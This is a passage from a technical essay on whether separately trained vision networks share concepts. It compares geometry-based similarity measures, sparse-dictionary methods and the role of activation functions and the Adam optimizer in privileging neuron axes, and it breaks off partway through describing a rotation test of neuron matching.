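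They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they used Procrustes distance instead, converted to a similarity score and computed on fewer pairs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

A measure based on *mutual nearest neighbors* held up much better. It finds the ten images nearest to each image in both models and computes the share that appear on both lists. For unrelated models this share is about 10 in 1,023, whatever their width, and the correlation with capability hardly changed (0.85 before and 0.84 after). Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, the neighbors of each image become more similar across models, but the distances between images do not. For instance, a poodle might have the same furry dogs as its nearest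 neighbors in two networks, while the distance from those dogs to the lorries differs.

Although the trend with capability mostly disappeared, all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain, even on CKA. Each pair matched an image model with a language model, so these results don't directly show how much similarity two image networks would lose.

The objection is weaker against Chen and Bonner. They scored universality on images they hadn't used for fitting, so unrelated networks should score near zero however wide they are. For the brain comparison, they chose each network's best layer on one set of images and computed its score on another. Gröger and colleagues also found that the chance level of RSA stays near zero at any width. Using more images greatly lowers the chance level of CKA, and with 50,000 images the random layers of 1,024 neurons would score only 0.02.

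Even if the objection succeeds completely, it doesn't help the neuron view, since nearest neighbors stay the same under rotation too. It would mean that networks share a looser kind of geometry than CKA suggested. (Superposition provably affects these measures as well, which is a separate problem.)

### Naming what the networks share

The deeper objection is that a rotation-invariant score doesn't identify any concepts. A researcher can't tell from a CKA of 0.9 whether two networks share a concept of fur, of curves, or of something nobody has thought of. Naming a shared concept requires choosing directions in the activation space, which reintroduces a basis.

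Defenders of the geometry view can reply that concepts needn't be identified in the neuron basis. If one rotates a network's activations, its principal components rotate with them, and every image keeps the same value on each component. Two networks with the same geometry therefore have the same principal components, as long as no two components have equal variance. One can also start with a concept such as fur, label images as furry or not, and fit a linear readout for fur in each network. This doesn't require choosing a basis for the whole space, but it only finds concepts that a person already had in mind.

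Principal components are chosen to capture variance, so they needn't match anything a person would name. Suppose furry images also tend to have more curves, with a correlation of 0.2. Network A has a separate neuron for each feature, but its principal components are the sum and the difference of fur and curves, with variances of 1.2 and 0.8. Network B's neurons carry exactly these mixtures, so describing network A by its principal components would make it as hard to read as network B.

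The number of universal dimensions also depends on the basis. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, one shared by every network and one unique to that network. Using the features as the basis gives one dimension with a universality of 1 and one with a universality of 0, while using their sum and difference gives two dimensions that both score 0.71. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that other bases, including sparse ones, might reveal more universality than principal components do. Their finding that most dimensions are idiosyncratic therefore depends partly on their use of principal components.

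Another option is to look for *non-negative factors*, which give every image a score of zero or more on every dimension. This suits features like fur, which an image can lack but can't have a negative amount of. Rotating non-negative scores usually makes some of them negative, so this requirement narrows the choice of directions in a way that variance alone does not. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which compares 162 models, also has to choose particular directions before examining what they represent.

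## The view that shared concepts are directions found by sparse dictionaries

Researchers who take the dictionary view choose directions by sparsity instead of variance. They hold that separately trained networks share concepts such as fur and dog heads, but that each network mixes these concepts across its neurons differently. They therefore have to separate the concepts within each network before comparing networks.

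### Why one neuron responds to cats and cars

This view rests on the observation that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, because the images they generated to activate it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but nothing in between. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to trace, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections.

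Superposition would produce neurons like this. A layer of *n* neurons has at most *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network that tolerates a little interference can therefore store many more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues think this frees neurons for more important tasks.

A layer with two neurons and three features shows how superposition works. Suppose a dog produces the activations (1, 0), lettering produces (0, 1), and a car produces (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to dogs at full strength and to cars at 0.71, so it looks polysemantic, and no neuron stands for cars alone. A later layer can still tell the three apart if each photograph shows only one. But a dog next to lettering produces (1, 1), the same activations as a car of strength 1.41. Superposition therefore works only if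 dogs and lettering rarely appear together, and a method for undoing it has to rely on that rarity too.

### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has a list of *latents*, each with its own direction in the activation space. The directions together form the dictionary. In the TopK version, the autoencoder processes an activation vector *a* as follows:

1. **Encode.** It subtracts a learned offset *b* from *a* and multiplies the result by a matrix *W*, which gives one score per latent.
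2. **Select.** It keeps the *k* largest scores and sets all the others to zero. The result is the code, *z*.
3. **Decode.** It multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's value in the code, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *â*.

In symbols, *z* = TopK(*W*(*a* − *b*)) and *â* = *zD*, where the rows of *D* are the dictionary directions. Training uses no concept labels and adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimize the reconstruction error ‖*a* − *â*‖ over a large collection of activations.

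Suppose an autoencoder has learned the dog, lettering and car directions above, uses the same directions for encoding, and has *k* = 1 and no offset. A photograph of a car scores 0.71 for dog, 0.71 for lettering and 1 for car. The autoencoder keeps only the car latent, and decoding gives back (0.71, 0.71) exactly. A photograph of a dog scores 1, 0 and 0.71, so the autoencoder keeps only the dog latent. A photograph of a dog next to lettering scores 1, 1 and 1.41, so the autoencoder keeps only the car latent. The reconstruction is still perfect, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents are right.

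The dictionary size controls how many directions are available. With only two latents, the autoencoder in the example couldn't give dogs, lettering and cars a direction each. With far too many, it might split one feature into several, such as dogs facing left and dogs facing right.

*k* limits how many directions can be active at once. If *k* is 1, a single direction has to represent an image of a dog on a beach. If *k* is very large, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the activations, and nothing favors meaningful directions. Researchers choose both numbers, so how many concepts a dictionary finds depends partly on their choices.

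Researchers usually apply the autoencoder to one patch or position of an image at a time. Many earlier autoencoders used an *L1 penalty* instead of a fixed *k*. This penalty adds the sum of the latents' values to the training error, which pushes most latents to zero.

### Curve detectors that no neuron reveals

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had found curve neurons. Gorton took the training data from ten positions in each ImageNet image, about five billion activations in total, and sampled positions with large activations more often because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small ones.

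Gorton tested the results by showing the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons. Olah and colleagues had described the curve neurons as covering the full range of orientations, but the family turned out to be incomplete, even though it is one of the best studied in any vision network.

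The dictionary also split neurons that seemed to detect two features. One neuron detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and its dictionary counterparts were a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into two single-curve latents and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that a dictionary's contents depend on its settings.

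A neuron-level survey can therefore undercount a family of concepts within a single network, which can make two networks appear to share fewer concepts than they do. Suppose two networks both represent curves in the same eight orientations, but each has clean neurons for only five of them. A survey of neurons could find as few as two of the eight orientations in common.

Gorton studied only one network, so the results can't show that other networks have the same hidden curve detectors. Gorton also calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples rather than a systematic count. Dictionaries can also miss features. InceptionV1 splits its layers into parallel branches, and Gorton's main curve dictionary covered only one of them. Later experiments on the whole layer found many features spread over several branches, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*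 (2025) also gives examples of superposition across layers.

### One code for three networks

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from one network to three. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and ViT, a vision transformer, from ImageNet labels. The training data were the three networks' final-layer activations for ImageNet images, with patches aligned so that each covered the same part of the image in every network.

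Each network has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all three use the same list of 6,144 latents, eight times the width of the widest layer. A training step picks one network at random and encodes its activations with TopK. It then decodes that single code with all three dictionaries, to reconstruct what every network computed for the same patches. If network *i* supplies the code *Z*ᵢ, the loss is

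*L* = Σⱼ ‖*A*ⱼ − *Z*ᵢ*D*ⱼ‖,

where *A*ⱼ holds the activations of network *j* and *D*ⱼ is its dictionary. The step then updates the encoder and dictionary of the network it picked. A latent that helps reconstruct all three networks lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single network, so training favors shared latents.

In this sense, two networks share a concept if they use the same latent, even if its direction differs between them. In the example of fur and curves, the fur latent would have the direction (1, 0) in network A and (0.71, 0.71) in network B. In principle, rotating either network's activations would not change whether the networks share the concept, because that network's encoder and dictionary could rotate with the activations.

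To count universal latents, Thasarathan and colleagues say that a latent *fires* for a network on a patch if its value exceeds a threshold. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of a latent's firings that come from network *i*. The latent's *firing entropy* is

FE = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃) / log 3.

This measure equals 1 if each of the three networks accounts for a third of a latent's firings, and 0 if one network accounts for all of them. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents scored 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a latent gets if it fires equally often for two networks and never for the third. Few latents scored below 0.2.

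Firing entropy is a weak test because it compares only how often a latent fires in each network. A latent that fired on cats in one network, on cars in another and on lettering in the third could still get a perfect score. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a latent fires for all three networks on the same patch, as a share of its firings in one network. Among the 1,000 latents that contribute most to each network's reconstruction, this share was between 50% and 80% for about the first 100, then declined gradually. Overall it was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

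These shares are far above chance. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each network, only one in 10,000 of its firings in one network would coincide with firings in both of the others. But the number of universal concepts is closer to 100 than to 1,000 if "universal" means that the concept's latent usually fires on the same patches in all three networks.

The most important shared latents covered a wide range of concepts:

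- **Colors and textures:** yellow, blue, wood, shell, tiling and brown grass
- **Shapes and layouts:** curves, crosses, thin wiry objects, and birds against the sky
- **Objects and parts:** bolts, keypads, dog faces without the eyes, and the open jaws of animals
- **Groups and scenes:** the faces of animals in a group, and auditoriums

To check whether a latent means the same thing in each network, Thasarathan and colleagues generated one image per network to activate that latent as strongly as possible. The images mostly matched, but DINOv2's curves were larger than the other two networks', and some of the images for brown grass contained birds.

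Other latents fired for only one network. DINOv2's responded to features such as converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. One of SigLIP's responded to both star shapes and the word "star", which makes sense for a network that learned from captions.

Thasarathan and colleagues also conclude that the most important concepts are the most universal. The number of patches on which a latent fired in all three networks correlated with its contribution to reconstruction at 0.63, and at 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 such patches. But part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, because a latent that fires often has more chances to fire in all three networks and also has a higher average activation, which is used to calculate its contribution.

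### Extracting concepts before comparing them

Training one code for several networks rewards sharing, so the training might create some of the sharing. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this by extracting each network's concepts separately. For a class such as "barbell", they take the images that a network assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and describe the patches' activations with ten non-negative concepts. They then predict each concept's strength from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

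They first tested the method on two networks designed to differ in a known way. Both learned to classify birds from photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the common eider, a duck, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help identify the bird. The first network developed a concept for the pink square, but predictions of that concept from the second network's neurons had a correlation of about zero with it. Two of the first network's other concepts were easy to predict from the second network's neurons.

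They then compared four pairs of ordinary networks, including a convolutional network with a vision transformer. Most concepts had similarities above 0.6, but three of the four pairs also had concepts that mattered to one network's decisions but that the other predicted poorly. For example, the convolutional network ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The best prediction from the transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and gym equipment, and too weakly to people.

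To test whether such differences affect behavior, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with those predicted from the other network. For important concepts, the worse the prediction, the more the network's output changed. Replacing the strengths of unimportant concepts had hardly any effect.

This method is less able than joint training to create the sharing it measures, but it tests a weaker claim. A concept gets a high score if some linear combination of the other network's neurons carries the information, whether or not a dictionary trained on that network would pick out the same direction. A correlation of 0.6 also leaves 64% of the variance unexplained.

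*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* applies a stricter test by pairing the non-negative dimensions of 162 models one to one. The study compares separately extracted concepts, although it derives them from the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects, not from a sparse dictionary of activations. After a correction for chance, the dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated extractions from the same model reached only about 0.84, so the highest score was about two thirds of a realistic maximum.

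Human raters found no recognizable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, so the dimensions that networks share are mostly ones people can name. But universal dimensions were no more important than others for reconstructing a model's similarities (the correlation was 0.01). This conflicts with the conclusion of Thasarathan and colleagues, although the two studies measure importance differently. I would be wary of assuming that concepts few networks share are unimportant.

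### Sharing the active latents and the directions

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) goes beyond giving networks a shared list of latents and makes them use the same latents for the same image. It does this by adding up the networks' scores for each latent before selecting the top *k*. The paper applies this method to DINO, which learned from images alone, and to the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Of the 8,192 latents, 84% were active in all three, compared with 45% for the universal autoencoder of Thasarathan and colleagues, and none were active in only one or two under *SPARC*.

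Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured how well the latents' concepts agreed, using Jaccard similarity, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. Their method scored 0.80 and the universal autoencoder scored 0.22. The improvement is useful to anyone who wants a common vocabulary for several models, but it is weaker as evidence that the models already had the same concepts, because the selection rule imposes much of the agreement.

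Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that in both earlier methods the networks share only the numbering of the latents, since each network keeps its own directions. Their method uses a fixed random projection to map every network's activations into a space of the same size. A single encoder then produces the code, and a learned gate divides each latent between a dictionary shared by all the networks and one private to each network.

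They compared the methods on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, using the share of variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains:

| Method | What the networks share | From the network's own code | From another network's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | Nothing | 0.71 | – |
| Universal autoencoder | Numbering of latents | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | Numbering and choice of active latents | 0.55 | 0.41 |
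| Zhu and Luo | Numbering and directions | 0.60 | – |

A code that the universal autoencoder computes from one network explains only a fifth of the variance in another (0.20), so the shared latents leave out most of what the networks compute.

Zhu and Luo's common dictionary explains 0.54 of the variance without the private dictionaries. They compare this with the other methods' scores of 0.20 and 0.41, but the comparison is uneven because the common dictionary reconstructs a network from its own code, whereas the other methods reconstruct one network from another's code. A more direct test used the shared part of one network's activations to find the same image among 50,000 in another network. This worked up to about a hundred times better than chance, though the success rates were low.

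Zhu and Luo also applied the common dictionary to CLIP, which was not used in training. They trained only a new linear map into the common space and a private dictionary for CLIP. The common dictionary then explained about half the variance in CLIP's activations. This is encouraging evidence that the dictionary can be reused, although the new linear map could rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to fit. They caution that the division into shared and private concepts is sensitive to the strength of the gate's penalty, which they have no principled way to choose.

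### What the view predicts

If two networks share features but mix them differently, their latents should match better than their neurons do. For networks A and B, the score would rise from 0.71 to 1 if fur and curves are sparse.

A fair test should use dictionaries trained separately on each network, so that joint training can't produce the match. It should also pair the latents one to one, as with neurons. Longon and colleagues have run a test of this kind.

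If most concepts already have their own neurons, as the neuron view holds, the latents will largely duplicate those neurons and the score will hardly rise. If networks instead share their geometry but no particular directions within it, there is no reason to expect latents to match better than neurons do. A failed match would be harder to interpret, because the dictionaries could have caused it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows that TopK directions can change when a dictionary is retrained on the same activations from a different random seed.

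## What makes the neuron axes special inside one network

Kornblith and colleagues' argument for ignoring rotations doesn't settle whether the activation function makes a network's neuron axes different from all other axes. If the neuron axes aren't different, there is little point in taking a neuron that responds to fur in one network and looking for its match in another.

### What ReLU does to a rotation

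Without an activation function, the axes are arbitrary. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer linear network, *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If a matrix *R* rotates the first layer's activations, changing the second layer's weights to *W*₂*R*⁻¹ undoes the rotation, because *W*₂*R*⁻¹*RW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁. The network still computes the same function, even though each neuron in the first layer now responds to something different.

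Rotating an activation before ReLU can give a different result from rotating it afterward. For example, with the activation (1, −1) and a 45-degree counterclockwise rotation, applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

The next layer can't always compensate for the difference, because ReLU discards information, and what it discards depends on the axes. Suppose the two neurons represent fur and curves, and two images have the activations (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 2), which still show which image has more curves. If the rotation comes first, the activations become (−1.41, 0) and (−2.83, 0), and ReLU sets both to (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the images.

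A short proof shows which invertible linear changes before ReLU can be replaced by a linear change after it. Suppose *A* is an invertible matrix and some matrix *B* satisfies ReLU(*Ax*) = *B* ReLU(*x*) for every *x*. Let *e*ᵢ be the activation with 1 in neuron *i* and 0 elsewhere.

1. Set *x* = −*e*ᵢ. The right side is zero, so ReLU(−*Ae*ᵢ) is zero too, and column *i* of *A* has no negative entries.
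2. Set *x* = *e*ᵢ. Since *Ae*ᵢ has no negative entries, ReLU leaves it alone, so *Be*ᵢ = *Ae*ᵢ. This holds for every *i*, so *B* = *A*.
3. Set *x* = *e*ᵢ − *te*ⱼ for a positive number *t* and a different neuron *j*. The right side is *Ae*ᵢ whatever *t* is. But if a row of *A* had positive entries in both columns, its value on the left would shrink as *t* grew. So no row has more than one positive entry.

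An invertible matrix of this kind has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out the same thing for other activation functions:

| Activation function | Linear changes it lets through |
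|---|---|
| None | Any invertible change |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of zeroing them | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Reordering |
| Bell curve | Reordering and sign flips |

They also prove a converse for ReLU. If all of its permitted changes map the same finite set of directions onto itself, those directions must lie along the neuron axes.

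The MLP units of a vision transformer usually use a smoother activation function, GELU. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU is also compatible only with transformations that combine reordering and rescaling, so the argument applies to those units too.

ReLU doesn't make every neuron's axis special. If a neuron's value is positive for every image, ReLU leaves it unchanged, as if there were no activation function. *Contravariance Theory* therefore counts an axis as used only if the neuron's value crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer depends on the result.

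### Rotating a trained network

The proof concerns all possible inputs, but a trained network only has to handle photographs, and retraining might find a repair that works well enough for those. Brown and colleagues tested this on a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network.

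The later layers could not compensate for the rotations, and the error rose significantly, with larger increases as the procedure reached deeper layers. The error was close to that of a network whose frozen layers had random weights, so the rotations had removed most of the benefit of training those layers. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also significantly hurt performance, again more in deeper layers.

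Godfrey and colleagues had already tested whether freezing a scrambled layer does harm regardless of how it is scrambled, using a Myrtle-CNN with a baseline accuracy of about 87%. In some runs they applied a random rotation to one layer, and in others a random reordering and positive rescaling. After the later layers were trained for 50 more epochs, the loss of accuracy was much smaller with the reordering and rescaling, which, unlike a random rotation, commute with ReLU.

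Rotation harmed the first few layers less than the others. This seems to count against the neuron view, because Li and colleagues found the best-matching neurons in those same layers. But rotation may have done little harm there only because the later layers can work with almost any early features. Earlier work had found that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network without much loss.

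Both experiments rotate a layer after training. If the rotation had been there from the start, the layer could have learned weights that cancelled it, and the trained network could have been just as good. The special directions are therefore the ones along which ReLU acts. They coincide with the neuron axes only because designers apply ReLU to each neuron separately.

### Changing the activation function

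If that is right, moving the activation function's directions should move the activations too. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird built activation functions that apply tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, along directions that seldom coincide with the neuron axes. One small network, trained to reconstruct pictures of handwritten digits, had 24 neurons in the layer under study and 48 of these directions. After training, its activations clustered around some of the 48 directions but not around the neuron axes.

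Training had adapted the layer under study to an activation function later in the network. The layer itself came before any activation function, so tanh had not directly shaped its values.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, then removed the special directions altogether. Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron, whereas the *isotropic* version shrinks the whole activation vector and keeps its direction:

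*f*(*x*) = tanh(‖*x*‖) *x*/‖*x*‖.

The isotropic function and ordinary tanh agree along each neuron axis, but only the isotropic function gives the same result whether any given rotation comes before or after it. For the earlier example of (1, −1) and a 45-degree rotation, the isotropic function gives (0.89, 0) in either order, while ordinary tanh gives (0.89, 0) if the rotation comes first and (1.08, 0) if it comes last.

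Bird trained five networks with ordinary tanh and five with an isotropic version to reconstruct CIFAR images through a layer of 18 neurons. The activations gathered into narrow beams along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with the isotropic version. Over training, the number of activations close to a plane through two neuron axes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic version. Leaky ReLU and an isotropic counterpart showed a similar contrast.

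*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats individual neurons as an artifact of the choice of activation function. Its experiments support this for small networks, but mostly through visual inspection of density plots. The diagonal beams also make the link to single neurons less clear, since an activation on a diagonal drives two neurons equally.

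Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, varied how strongly the activation function depends on the axes. They trained 16-layer networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, on handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the input direction to which the weights respond most strongly, then measured how well these directions agreed between neighboring layers. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random directions score about 0.05.

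| Activation function | Agreement between neighboring layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 91% |
| Nonlinear, but treats all directions alike | 0.44 | 96% |
| Leaky ReLU, negative values × 0.9 | 0.27 | 93% |
| Leaky ReLU, negative values × 0.5 | 0.53 | 97% |
| Leaky ReLU, negative values × 0.1 | 0.91 | 97% |
| ReLU | 0.96 | 98% |

Without an activation function, each layer's axes can rotate relative to the next layer's without affecting the loss. ReLU keeps all the layers on the same axes. A nonlinear activation function that treats all directions alike produced less than half of ReLU's agreement between layers, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the effect. This study measures agreement between layers of the same network, not what any single neuron responds to.

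### Training networks toward or away from given axes

If the axes matter to the computation, some choices of axes may work better than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, a poster abstract for the Vision Sciences Society. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs to classify CIFAR-10 images. An extra term in each network's training objective either rewarded or penalized a high soft matching score between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network.

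The rewarded networks were significantly more accurate than the penalized ones at every layer, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers take this as evidence that privileged axes improve performance when the activation function breaks the symmetry between directions. The wider gap in deeper layers is consistent with the rotation experiments.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the axes. A soft matching score falls both when a network mixes the same features differently and when it has different features. A network penalized for resembling a competent classifier may have to give up useful features, while a rewarded network can copy them. A more convincing test would penalize the matching score while rewarding CKA, so that the axes changed but the geometry did not. The abstract also gives significance levels but no accuracies, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

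### Outliers in the residual stream

No activation function acts on a transformer's residual stream, so its axes should be as arbitrary as those of a linear network. Training should then spread each feature over all *d* coordinates, with about 1/√*d* of its strength in each, or about 3% in a stream with 1,280 coordinates.

Transformers don't behave this way. Other researchers had reported *outliers* in large language models, coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues also found them in a 200-million-parameter language model. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

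To measure the effect without a cutoff, they used *kurtosis*, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation would roughly follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 once they rotated the activations. Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

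- **Layer normalization** treats coordinates slightly differently from one another. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained.
- **Limited numerical precision** could favor the original axes. They rotated the stream of a trained model and adjusted the weights to match, and the model's loss barely changed.
- **A need for special axes** would make a model train worse without them. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these did as well as the ordinary model, with a kurtosis near 3 in the stream.

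When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. They almost vanished when each layer had its own rotation. So the model doesn't need special axes in the stream, but something in training creates them when the layers share coordinates.

They mainly suspected Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. Suppose the gradient for two weights stays at (3, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so it moves both weights about equally. If we rotated the axes so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along that axis alone. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

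Elhage and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Adam was the cause. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though Adam needed only about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in that model, but the model is tiny.

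Adam may also benefit from the original axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when the weight space is randomly rotated. This needn't conflict with the results from Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, because they rotated activations entering and leaving the residual stream, not the weights that Adam updates.

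### Vision transformers

The symmetry argument therefore applies to a vision transformer's MLP units but not to its residual stream coordinates. If those coordinates are special, the cause must be something else. There is evidence that the optimizer is the cause, but it comes from language models.

Some vision transformers do have outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four extremely large activations per image, in specific coordinates and on only a few patches. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had none of these, but one of its coordinates was large on every patch.

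The values of these activations hardly changed across 1,000 images. When the researchers set the two largest in CLIP to zero, its accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The network's computation depends heavily on these coordinates, even though they carry hardly any information about the image and represent no visual concept.

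Why networks need these constants is a separate question from why the constants line up with coordinates. In small language models, the massive activations disappeared when the researchers added constant terms to the attention mechanism, which passes information between positions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave language models a separate channel for their answer, and the outliers reappeared in that channel.

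ReLU and GELU don't justify treating residual-stream coordinates as neurons. If those coordinates don't match across networks, that is weak evidence against the neuron view, because the case for that view is much stronger for MLP units. If they do match, it's worth checking whether a few outliers produce the result. Researchers have found that a few outlier coordinates dominate several standard similarity measures in GPT-2, a language model.

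### From special axes to nameable concepts

The activation function seems to affect which directions people can name. Godfrey and colleagues used *network dissection*, which counts the neurons that line up with a concept from a fixed list. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU after each residual connection, the share of such neurons fell as they rotated the axes. In a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point, the share rose. Both of these networks had far fewer nameable neurons in any basis.

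*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes one reason training might put separate features on separate axes. If activations can't be negative and large ones are penalized, the penalty is lowest when each neuron carries one feature. Suppose fur and curves vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. With one feature per neuron, adding 1 to each neuron keeps both from going negative, and their squared activations add up to 2.67 on average. If the neurons instead carry the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, their values can fall to −1.41. Each neuron then needs an offset of 1.41, which raises the average total to 4.67 for the same information.

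This argument holds only if features are roughly independent and there is a penalty on activity. Even then, each feature can't have its own neuron when there are more features than neurons. A privileged basis alone doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents a single feature. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars, even though the network uses ReLU, which makes that neuron's axis as privileged as any curve detector's.

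A privileged basis need not be the same across networks, because ReLU makes rotation harmful whichever features lie on the axes. Brown and colleagues showed how much damage rotation does within a network, and also found that separately trained networks do not converge on the same axes.

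## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes

In 2023, two groups disagreed about whether separately trained networks converge on a common set of neuron axes. Brown and colleagues concluded that they do not, while Khosla and Williams concluded that they do to a degree. Both groups trained ResNet20, a small convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Most of it arises because the groups compared their matching scores with different baselines.

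### Matching as a transport problem

The soft matching score of Khosla and Williams treats the pairing of neurons as a problem of shipping goods between warehouses. Suppose one layer has *N* neurons and the other has *M*. Each neuron in the first layer is a warehouse that holds 1/*N* of the total stock, and each neuron in the second is a warehouse that needs 1/*M* of it. A shipping plan *P* lists the amount *P*ᵢⱼ that goes from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. Every sender has to ship everything it holds, and every receiver has to end up with exactly what it needs. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two neurons, the score is

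*s* = max Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and the maximum over all allowed plans. When the layers are the same size, some best plan never splits a neuron's stock, which is why the score then reduces to one-to-one matching.

For example, suppose one network has a fur neuron and a curve neuron, and the other has neurons for fur, curves and lettering, with all three features uncorrelated. Each neuron has a weight of 1/2 in the first network and 1/3 in the second. The fur and curve neurons in the first network are each matched to their counterparts with a weight of 1/3, at a correlation of 1. The remaining 1/6 from each can only go to the lettering neuron, at a correlation of zero, so the score is 0.67.

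The score also depends on how many copies of a neuron each network has. Suppose the smaller network has one fur neuron and one curve neuron, each with weight 1/2, and the larger network has two identical fur neurons and one curve neuron, each with weight 1/3. All of the smaller network's fur weight goes to the two fur copies. Only 1/3 of the curve neuron's weight of 1/2 fits on its counterpart, so the remaining 1/6 goes to a fur neuron. The score is 0.83, even though the two networks have the same features on their axes.

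### Rotating one network by degrees

Khosla and Williams used a rotation test to decide whether separately trained networks have matching neurons (the *convergent basis hypothesis*) or only matching geometry (the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*).

They drew a random rotation *Q* and applied it to one network's activations in steps. The partial rotation is *Q*^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If *Q* were a turn of 60 degrees, *Q*^0.5 would be a turn of 30 degrees. At each step they recomputed the soft matching score against the other, unrotated network.

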